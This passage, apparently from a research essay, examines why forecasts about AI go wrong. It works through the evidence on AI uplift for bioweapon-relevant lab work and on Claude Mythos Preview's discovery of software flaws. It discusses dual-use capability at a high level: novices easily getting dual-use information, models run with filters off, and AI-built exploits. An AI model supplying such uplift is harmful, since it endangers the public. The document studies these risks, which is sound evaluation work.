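The 0.24 comes from chance. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves that squared error splits exactly this way once the evaluator has declared what information counts, and that no forecaster limited to that information can get an error below the part due to chance. The public claim of 10 percent adds 0.25 to the 0.24. Removing the incentive distortion first would raise the claim from 10 to 20 percent and reduce the error by 0.09, while removing it after the other two errors would raise the claim from 50 to 60 percent and reduce the error by only 0.01.

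Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, handle the same problem by averaging the reductions in error over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. Here it assigns 0.125 to missing information, 0.075 to misjudgement and 0.05 to incentives, in proportion to the gaps.

Dividing the miss is also harder if the public claim affected the outcome. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) models a forecast that leads someone to act, so that the outcome depends partly on what the forecaster said. If people heeded a warning, *A*, *K* and *B* all have to be forecasts of what would happen given their response. Suppose a precaution cut the chance of harm from 60 to 10 percent, and no harm followed. An evaluator who left *A* at 60 percent would attribute a large difference to luck, when most of it was due to the precaution.

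### Estimating what nobody can observe

Only the outcome and the public claim are on record, and the claim may not include a number, as the GPT-2 case showed. The evaluator has to find a substitute for each of the other three quantities.

| Quantity | Substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Pooled forecast of skilled people who read everything that existed, including private files, and don't know the outcome | Outsiders seldom see the private files |
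| *K* | Pooled forecast of similar people who read only what the forecaster had | Nobody can fully reconstruct what a specialist knows from experience |
| *B* | A confidential answer, or an internal document from the time | The forecaster may simply repeat the public figure |

Errors in these substitutes move part of the miss from one gap to the next without changing the total. If a panel puts *A* at 50 percent instead of 60, the unforeseeable gap grows to 0.50 and the missing-information gap shrinks to 0.15, but the sum is still 0.90. The evaluator therefore can't check the estimates by confirming that the gaps add up, and should report a range for each gap.

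Language models are cheap and can read a whole file, but a model trained after the event may already have learned the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, reports that it is surprisingly difficult to limit such a system to the news available on a past date. Models may also share the biases of the people they are supposed to check. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the biases of language models and those of human forecasters before the release of ChatGPT, and suggests that the models acquired these biases from their training data. The comparison covers only five categories of question, so it is far from conclusive. But a model with the same bias as the forecaster would put *K* too close to *B* and make the misjudgement look smaller than it was.

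The same division works for forecasts of quantities. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the security test Cybench was 20 points too low. The published score that the organisers overlooked accounts for at least 10 of those points, if respondents would have expected the same gain from the higher starting figure. Incentives probably explain very little, since few respondents had any reason to distort their answers. The rest could come from private facts, from a mistaken belief that companies would hide high scores, or from progress that nobody could have foreseen. Nobody has estimated *A* or *K* for this question, so the rest can't be divided among these causes.

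### Noise inside the misjudgement gap

Misjudgement can be bias or noise, and a single forecast isn't enough to tell which. The error is bias if the scientist would have answered 20 percent on any day of the week. It is noise if they would have said 20 percent on Monday and 50 percent on Friday, and the average, 35 percent, is the best use of their information. Satopää and colleagues list several sources of noise, including unreliable memory and the difficulty of turning a vague hunch into a number. For example, one person may use "very likely" to mean 80 percent and another to mean 95 percent.

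An evaluator can measure noise without waiting for an outcome. In a noise audit, several people read the same file and answer separately, or one person answers again after forgetting the first answer. Differences in information cannot explain the scatter, because the file is the same each time. People may still disagree because they started from different assumptions, as the sceptics and worried forecasters did in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, so repeated answers from one person are a better measure of noise.

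Suppose each forecaster is on average 15 points too low, with independent scatter around that average and a standard deviation of 10 points. One person's expected squared error is 15² + 10² = 325. For the average of 25 people, it is 15² + 10²/25 = 229. Noise accounts for about 31 percent of the individual's error but less than 2 percent of the group's. Most scored AI forecasts are medians of dozens or hundreds of answers, so independent noise is a poor explanation for their misses.

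### The bias-information-noise model

Satopää and colleagues developed the bias-information-noise (BIN) model to estimate how much bias and noise a group of forecasters has, given enough forecasts and outcomes. They introduce it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25 percent before the first toss. The table gives the average Brier score for four kinds of forecaster.

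| Forecaster | Forecasts over many rounds | Average forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Also sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.13 |
| Thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | Always 36% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.25 |

The informed forecaster and the noisy one both say 0 percent half the time and 50 percent half the time, so telling them apart requires comparing their forecasts with the outcomes. The informed forecaster says 50 percent when two heads are more likely, while the noisy one says it at random.

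For real events, the model replaces the coins with a hidden score, *Z*, which is the sum of everything that pushes the event towards or away from happening, including future developments. The event happens if *Z* is above zero. Across many events, *Z* has a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean that depends on how often such events happen. If 19 percent of them do, the mean is about −0.88.

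Each forecaster forms an impression of the score, *X*, from signals that may or may not be relevant. The model describes these impressions with three parameters:

bias = mean of *X* − mean of *Z*

information = covariance of *X* and *Z*

noise = variance of *X* − information

A bias of zero is ideal. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything that will determine the outcome, and noise can be any number from 0 upwards. The forecaster then states the probability

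Φ(*X* / √(1 − information))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given point. Dividing by the square root makes better-informed forecasters give more extreme probabilities.

The analyst observes only probabilities and outcomes, and infers the parameters from them. The share of events that happened determines the mean of *Z*. Forecasts that are too high or too low overall indicate bias. The more closely the forecasts track the outcomes, the more information the group has, and the remaining variation is noise. In practice, a computer estimates all the parameters together, with a range of uncertainty for each.

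This works only if forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about them would correct for them, and the corrected forecasts would look just like those of an unbiased forecaster with less information.

The hidden scale is useful because noise doesn't cancel out among probabilities close to zero, which have more room to rise than to fall. In the model, if 19 percent of events happen and forecasters have no bias, a noise level of 0.91 raises their average forecast to about 26 percent. A group that seems alarmist about rare disasters may just be noisy. Noise doesn't raise the median forecast in this way, which is a good reason to prefer the median in surveys about catastrophe.

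### What the intelligence tournaments showed

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. According to Satopää's lecture slides, also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*, the tournaments had over 20,000 forecasters and more than 500 questions. The analysis covers the Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research teams, and mainly uses forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. A "yes" answer always meant a change from the status quo.

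The project randomly assigned some participants to a tutorial in probability and some to work in teams. Each year it also grouped the top 2 percent together as superforecasters. The last three columns of the table show how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

| Change | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
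| Training for individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams instead of trained individuals | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters instead of untrained individuals | 0.19 to 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction made the largest contribution every time, even for training designed to reduce bias. The researchers estimate that removing all noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about 50 percent. Removing all bias would cut it by about 25 percent, as would supplying all missing information.

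These percentages come from the fitted model and don't match the observed scores exactly. The observed score was about 58 percent lower for superforecasters than for untrained individuals, but the three contributions add up to only 47 percent. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise estimate could include systematic effects that the model leaves out, though they consider this unlikely after testing it on simulated and experimental data.

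The model also can't separate unforeseeable events from missing information, because its information parameter compares forecasters with someone who knows everything, including the future, and would score 1. Untrained individuals scored 0.32 and superforecasters 0.60. If the superforecasters' score is roughly the best people can achieve, as the researchers suggest, then 0.28 of the individuals' 0.68 shortfall was avoidable. Some of the other 0.40 may reflect secrets held by governments rather than unforeseeable events.

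Incentive distortion appears as bias in the model. About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams because they had pushed their forecasts too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some were trying too hard to come first. Someone who believes an event has a 5 percent chance but reports 0.5 percent expects a 95 percent chance of a slightly better score and a 5 percent chance of a heavy penalty. The researchers can't confirm this motive because nobody asked the superforecasters for their private beliefs.

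### What averages and markets remove

Different ways of combining forecasts remove different errors. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, applied the model to the same tournaments and found that a simple average worked almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained individuals, the noise reduction improved the Brier score by 0.07. But averaging also added some bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by 0.02, for a net gain of about 0.05.

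Averaging adds this bias by pulling probabilities towards 50 percent. The researchers could remove most of it by averaging on the model's hidden scale and converting the result back into a probability. An evaluator who pools a panel's answers to estimate *A* or *K* should probably do the same.

Averaging loses information because it treats all disagreement as noise. If one forecaster in ten has seen a decisive test result, the average barely reflects it. Prediction markets let that person bet more. The two markets studied improved all three components, although the data came from only one year. Among superforecasters, a plain average did about as well as more complex statistical methods, perhaps because they already shared most of the useful information.

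A prediction market might reveal more of what AI company staff know than a survey median does, but those staff may have confidentiality agreements, or shares worth far more than any winnings.

### Whether the model can explain AI forecasts

No published study appears to have fitted the BIN model to forecasts about AI. The closest, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), applied it to forecasts made by language models. The researchers trained models with different scoring rules as the reward and compared each with the untrained version. Training on the Brier score helped mainly by increasing information, while training on a logarithmic score had a comparatively large effect on noise. The study is about how AI systems forecast, so it can't explain why people misjudge AI.

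The main obstacle is the shortage of independent questions. The intelligence tournament comparisons used 87 to 191 questions, on subjects as different as bond yields and Ebola. In a simulation with 75 forecasters per group, the estimates were very uncertain with ten questions and became much more precise as the number approached 200. The 2022 existential risk tournament had 38 resolved questions by mid-2025, only a few of them about AI. Scores on AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, which conflicts with the model's assumption that questions are independent. The researchers found that the model still works when questions are mildly to moderately dependent, but they warn that strongly related events, such as economic indicators, need an adapted method.

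A simpler formula works for a single forecaster's record. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) sets it out as

average squared error = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the error from always forecasting the base rate, discrimination is the reduction in error from telling cases apart, and miscalibration is the error added by stating the wrong probabilities. In the coin game, the biased forecaster's miscalibration is 0.01 and the noisy one's is 0.06. The formula puts bias and noise in the same term, so it measures how much better the forecasts could have been but doesn't show which of the two made them worse. It too requires a long record of resolved questions.

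### What each cause predicts

Without enough data for a full statistical model, an evaluator can still compare what each cause predicts under the four kinds of test.

| Cause | After disclosure of a missing fact | When the wording changes | In confidence | Across many independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable events | No such fact existed | No change | No change | Errors cancel out |
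| Missing information | Forecast moves towards the outcome | No change | No change | Errors cancel out |
| Bias | Forecast moves too little or too far | Most people's answers shift the same way | No change | Errors often lean one way |
| Noise | Average moves correctly, scatter remains | Answers shift at random | Scatter remains | Errors mostly cancel out, but forecasts are too extreme |
| Incentive distortion | Private belief moves, public claim may not | Little change unless the wording alters the stakes | Answer moves to the private belief | Errors lean whichever way benefits the speaker |

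It usually makes sense to test for incentive distortion first. Until the evaluator knows what the forecaster believes, a public claim that stays the same after a new fact is disclosed could mean that the forecaster is stubborn, distrusts the fact, or believes it and won't say so.

Bias and incentive distortion can both push errors in one direction. Asking people confidentially normally distinguishes the two, but not when they have come to believe what benefits them. It is then more useful to check whether their views change when their stakes do, although beliefs may take years to adjust.

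Unforeseeable events and missing information lead to the same predictions in three of the four columns. The only way to tell them apart is to prove that the decisive fact already existed on the day of the warning, which usually requires access to company records.

Missing information can also look like bias when the questions are related. If outsiders don't know that a company has a much stronger unreleased model, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and security tests may all be too low, even if every forecaster reasoned well. Confidential forecasts from staff who had used the model would help show whether this was the cause. If the staff's forecasts were accurate, the outsiders probably lacked information. If the staff's forecasts were also too low, not knowing about the model can't be the whole explanation.

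## A worked case: AI help with biological weapons

The warning about AI help with biological weapons has the fullest record of any warning about AI, because forecasters made numerical predictions of both AI's test scores and its practical help, and researchers then measured both. This record is enough to try out the tests for missing information, bias and incentives, but nobody has the data to measure each of the four gaps between a public claim and the outcome.

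### The warnings

One of the best-known warnings came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, 2023). Fox News reported that he said certain steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his main warning. Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

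This warning is easier to check than OpenAI's about GPT-2 because it has a deadline, as it concerns the systems of July 2025 to July 2026. But it uses the word "substantial" instead of a probability, and it combines two claims: that AI will supply the missing knowledge, and that more people will then be able to attack. Anthropic did not publish the data from its study, so outsiders couldn't check the starting point of the extrapolation.

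Forecasts of such attacks are older than language models, and some are hard to score even when they give a probability and a deadline. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* cites a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, which arguably count as such an attack, though most readers of the survey probably had something else in mind.

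### The first experiments

In the early experiments, researchers asked people to plan an attack on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of this research, describes a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to do this. No group worked without AI, so the exercise could not measure uplift.

The research institute RAND added a comparison by giving 45 people internet access and some of them a chatbot as well. The plans from the groups with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. But the comparison was very small. According to Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, there were 15 teams and four scenarios, and only one team per scenario used each of the two chatbots. RAND wrote in its abstract that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger conclusion,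 that language models do not increase the risk, and thinks it may be overstated because the researchers studied only planning.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy scores improved by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results were useful evidence about 2023 models, but Amodei's warning was about models that did not exist yet.

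### A test score that came years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's first biology study, which surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and the institute reports that 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts' median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong.

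The median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 percent. When o3 and each expert answered the same questions from the expert's own field, o3 beat 94 percent of the experts.

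The respondents lacked one decisive fact because it was not yet public. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, so AI passed the mark about two months after it closed. TIME also reports that Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, was testing AI systems on these same questions. The respondents did not know this, and his team published its results in April.

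Other clues were public. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, so anyone who followed AI news knew that a much stronger model was coming. Forecasters could also have extrapolated from the progress of earlier models. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only part of the virology test had risen more than fourfold. These results came out too late for the survey, but most of the models were already available, and a forecaster could have tried them on a few virology problems.

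Respondents also had to guess how well the virologists would do. According to the study's abstract, the researchers measured the human teams only after they had the survey results. Someone could have predicted o3's score exactly and still given a date in the 2030s by assuming that a top team would score 80 percent. If many respondents did this, part of their error came from overestimating the virologists, not from underestimating AI. Asking for the two scores separately would have shown how much each contributed.

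Missing information therefore explains a good part of this forecasting error, but probably not all of it. A forecaster who knew about o3 but not about Donoughe's tests could easily have predicted 2026 or 2027. Most experts predicted between 2030 and 2040, which made little allowance for the pace of progress they could already see. Incentives are an unlikely cause, because biosecurity experts who wanted attention for their field would have gained more by saying the danger was close.

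### The fivefold increase was a hypothetical

TIME reported in a headline that, according to experts, today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That figure follows from the survey, because the experts had put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI reached a certain level, and AI had since reached it. But they were answering a hypothetical question, and most of them thought that level was at least five years away. Many may have pictured a world in which AI had advanced in every other respect too.

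A later survey suggests that the risk estimates did not rise as the hypothetical answers implied. After o3 had met the condition, Parry and colleagues asked a different group of 77 forecasters about the risk in 2028, and the median was again 0.3 percent. Their definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. The two groups may have held different views, or the second may have assumed that safeguards would work. Still, 1.5 percent is a poor summary of what experts believed once the test result was known. TIME reported that the institute planned to put the questions to the original experts again, which would be a much better check.

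If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts expected safeguards to cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over 0.3 percent. These demanding safeguards would require developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against misuse, and major economies to make DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. TIME noted that suppliers had no legal duty to screen, so the 0.4 percent figure was not an estimate of the risk under the policies of 2025.

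### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, directly tested how much AI helps in practice. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody told the participants how to do the tasks. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

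The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that stand in for making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the difference between roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI and 7 points better.

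AI did show signs of helping with parts of the work. With AI, 69 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who gets past a late step has already got past the earlier ones.

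Small advantages at each step can go undetected in a trial of this size. Suppose finishing means getting past ten obstacles, and AI cuts the chance of failing at each from 25 to 20 percent. Completion would rise from 0.75¹⁰, about 6 percent, to 0.8¹⁰, about 11 percent. That roughly doubles the odds of success, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

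### Two ways to overestimate success with AI

Someone who predicts too much success with AI may have overrated AI's help, or may have overrated what novices can do anyway. The two errors add up:

miss with AI = miss without AI + (expected gain − actual gain)

The actual gain was −1.4 points. The table applies the formula to the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected and to the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

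| Forecaster | Without AI | With AI | Miss from overrating novices | Miss from overrating AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 1.4 points | 9.4 points |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 5.4 points | 16.4 points |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 12.2 points | 23.0 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 23.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | | |

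The virologists made a very large error, but two-thirds of it came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected nearly a third to succeed with a search engine. Their estimate of how much AI would add was about as accurate as the superforecasters' and more accurate than that of the group as a whole. Quoting only their 40 percent estimate would suggest that virologists are especially prone to exaggerating AI's contribution, which the figures don't support.

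The conclusion also changes if we treat the forecasts as predictions of relative uplift, meaning the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The median forecasts imply a ratio of 2 for the superforecasters, 2.25 for the whole group and 1.33 for the virologists. All three lie inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't refute them, although it does refute the forecast success rates. The virologists' ratio is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42.

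### Testing the causes

Chance could more easily explain why the forecasts were too high for the group without AI than for the group with it. If the true success rate without AI were 12 percent, the median forecast, five or fewer of 76 people would still succeed about 9 percent of the time. If the true rate with AI were 27 percent, four or fewer of 77 would succeed about one time in a million. Even if that rate were 16 percent, as the superforecasters predicted, four or fewer would succeed only 0.4 percent of the time.

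Missing information is a plausible cause, because no comparable trial existed. Hong and colleagues say that earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. But the trial's planners knew more about the tasks than the virologists did, having consulted experts and run pilot tests, and their assumption for the AI group was just as far off as the virologists' forecast. It is therefore unclear whether more of the information available at the time would have helped.

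Some evidence points to bias. People who learned a skill long ago often forget how hard it was, which would explain why the virologists were so optimistic about novices working without AI. They may also have underestimated how quickly the chance of success shrinks when a novice has to complete several tasks. If the three tasks were independent, a 30 percent chance of completing all of them would require a 67 percent chance on each. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 55 percent of the internet-only group grew cells, but only 18 and 12 percent completed the other two tasks. A survey could test this second explanation by asking a random half of the virologists about each task before asking about all three.

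The tendency to overestimate how much AI will help may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects of interventions in social science studies.

Incentives don't explain the pattern well. Forecasters who wanted to make AI look dangerous would have predicted few successes without it and many with it. The virologists instead predicted many successes without AI, which made it look less important. The biosecurity experts have the most obvious professional interest in alarm, yet their medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters, who have little to gain either way, also expected AI to double the success rate. This doesn't rule out that some individuals distorted their answers, since nobody compared those answers with what the same people said in public or in confidence.

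The differences between the groups are uncertain. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got a p-value of 0.065 for the forecasts with AI and 0.179 for those without. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Comparing superforecasters with all the specialists gave p-values of 0.239 with AI and 0.727 without. Parry and colleagues also resampled the answers repeatedly, and the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 percent of the samples, which only suggests that the order is real.

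One trial also does not show that superforecasters judge biology better. Williams found in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave lower estimates than biorisk experts for most biological catastrophes. If superforecasters tend to expect little change, that habit would have helped them in this trial and hurt them when they forecast AI's scores in mathematics.

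### How the result changed people's minds

Three months after the first survey, the institute told the forecasters the result and asked them again. This comes close to the direct test for missing information. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The forecasters lowered their risk estimate by only a third when they learned that the real success rate was about 5 percent, rather than the 27 percent they had predicted. Their estimates for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 differed by more. Their median risk was 0.7 percent if 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, but less than half that, 0.3 percent, if only 5 percent of the AI group succeeded.

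They may have had good reasons. A null result with the models of summer 2025 is weak evidence about 2028, and novices are only one source of the risk. We can't tell how much of the change came from the result, because there was no comparison group, and the forecasters had also seen one another's answers and three months of other news.

### Why a high score and a failed experiment are compatible

In the virology test, an expert writes a precise question and the AI system answers it. In the trial, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand. An AI system can be excellent at answering experts' questions and still add little to what a beginner can do.

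Hong and colleagues found signs of trouble at each of these points. The models often made mistakes on one of the harder tasks, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it had helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, although that comparison was not randomised.

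*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) helps to separate the causes because its participants were also novices but worked only on a computer. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent interval: 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. So a lack of background knowledge doesn't stop people from benefiting from AI when the task is to answer questions. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so even here the novices didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

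The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different tasks and their participants worked for very different lengths of time. It still suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the manual work. It also suggests that the experts who expected AI to match virologists only after 2030 made a different mistake from the forecasters who expected it to help novices in the laboratory.

The same study is also relevant to the safeguards experts were counting on. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses from the models. Much of that information also has ordinary scientific uses, so this doesn't show that the models would have helped with an openly malicious request.

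### What the developers' ratings claimed

The companies raised their biological risk ratings as this evidence came in. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That July it began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, which it described as a precaution taken without definitive evidence. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on similar grounds in May. *AI and Biological Risk* considers the two companies' assessments the most thorough that any developer has published.

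The trial included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August, so it tested some of the models that had prompted the precautions. We need a threshold to judge whether the result contradicts the ratings. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus like influenza. The gain in Active Site's trial was probably no more than 7 percentage points, and on a simpler virus, so the mid-2025 models fell short of that threshold. But the companies had said only that they could not rule out the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

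The same researcher, Luca Righetti, wrote the report that proposes the threshold, co-wrote the institute's 2025 forecasting study and is a senior author of the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and might welcome a finding of no effect. But the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups, so it would have been hard for anyone to steer the result.

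Anthropic has since reported larger effects among people with more training. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, AI nearly doubled the performance of PhD-level biologists on a written virology task. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists planning a catastrophic scenario scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic ran these trials on its own products and measured written plans rather than laboratory work.

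### What nobody has tested

The deadline in Amodei's warning passed in July 2026, but we can check only part of the warning. AI did supply expert-level answers about virology within his two to three years. We don't know whether the systems of 2026 enable "many more actors" to do the work, because as of October 2026 nobody has published a hands-on trial of novices using 2026 models. The only large trial used models from the very start of the period he gave.

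The trial also left out some of the people and steps that matter most. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for testing people with scientific training because they may be the greater concern. They are better able than beginners to spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Active Site gave its participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they practised separate tasks instead of completing a whole project. Someone planning an attack would have to get the laboratory and materials and complete the whole project without attracting attention.

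After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. The middle half of their 2026 forecasts ran from 6 to 7.5 percent, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They probably agreed so closely because they had all just seen the same result. Two or three unusually capable participants would be enough to move the outcome outside that range.

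## A worked case: the 2026 warnings about AI and hacking

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. This warning is easier to check than the one about biological weapons, because people can test for software flaws without endangering anyone. Outsiders began testing Anthropic's examples within days.

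### Four claims in one announcement

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's technical evidence for four claims that need separate checks.

| Claim | Support that Anthropic offered in April |
|---|---|
| The model finds serious flaws | Thousands that the model rated high or critical in severity; outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports |
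| It can turn flaws into working attacks | Engineers with no security training asked for one in the evening and had it the next morning |
| It far exceeds earlier models | 181 working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser, against 2 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| General release would be dangerous | An argument that attackers could benefit before defenders had repaired their software |

The 181 attacks are successful attempts, not separate flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws involved. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also said that the model surpassed all but the most skilled human researchers.

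The fourth claim was conditional. Anthropic said it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs (quoted in Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). Live Science's *Claude Mythos explained* reports that the idea that the model was "too powerful to release" caught on quickly anyway, much as a similar phrase had with GPT-2.

### Most of the reported flaws were real

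Mozilla provided some of the best early support for the first claim. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that one Firefox release fixed 271 security flaws that the model had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It bases a high rating on the kind of error a flaw causes and generally doesn't check whether an attacker could use it, so the 180 figure isn't a count of ways to take over someone's computer. Firefox also has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws.

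Anthropic's own figures cover far more software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. It had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them.

| Result of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
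| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it rated the severity of more than a third of these findings too high. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of the 198 reports they reviewed.

The people who maintain the software agreed even less with Claude's severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Maintainers know better than a contractor whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, though they may prefer to think of their own mistakes as minor. Each comparison used a different set of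 findings, so we can't measure the decline in agreement exactly.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws, including those found by its other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and accepted 94.2 percent. That rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings. The accepted findings also include flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

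Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers by then, and knew of 629 fixes. A low number of fixes could mean the flaws are unimportant or that the maintainers, many of them volunteers, are overworked. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

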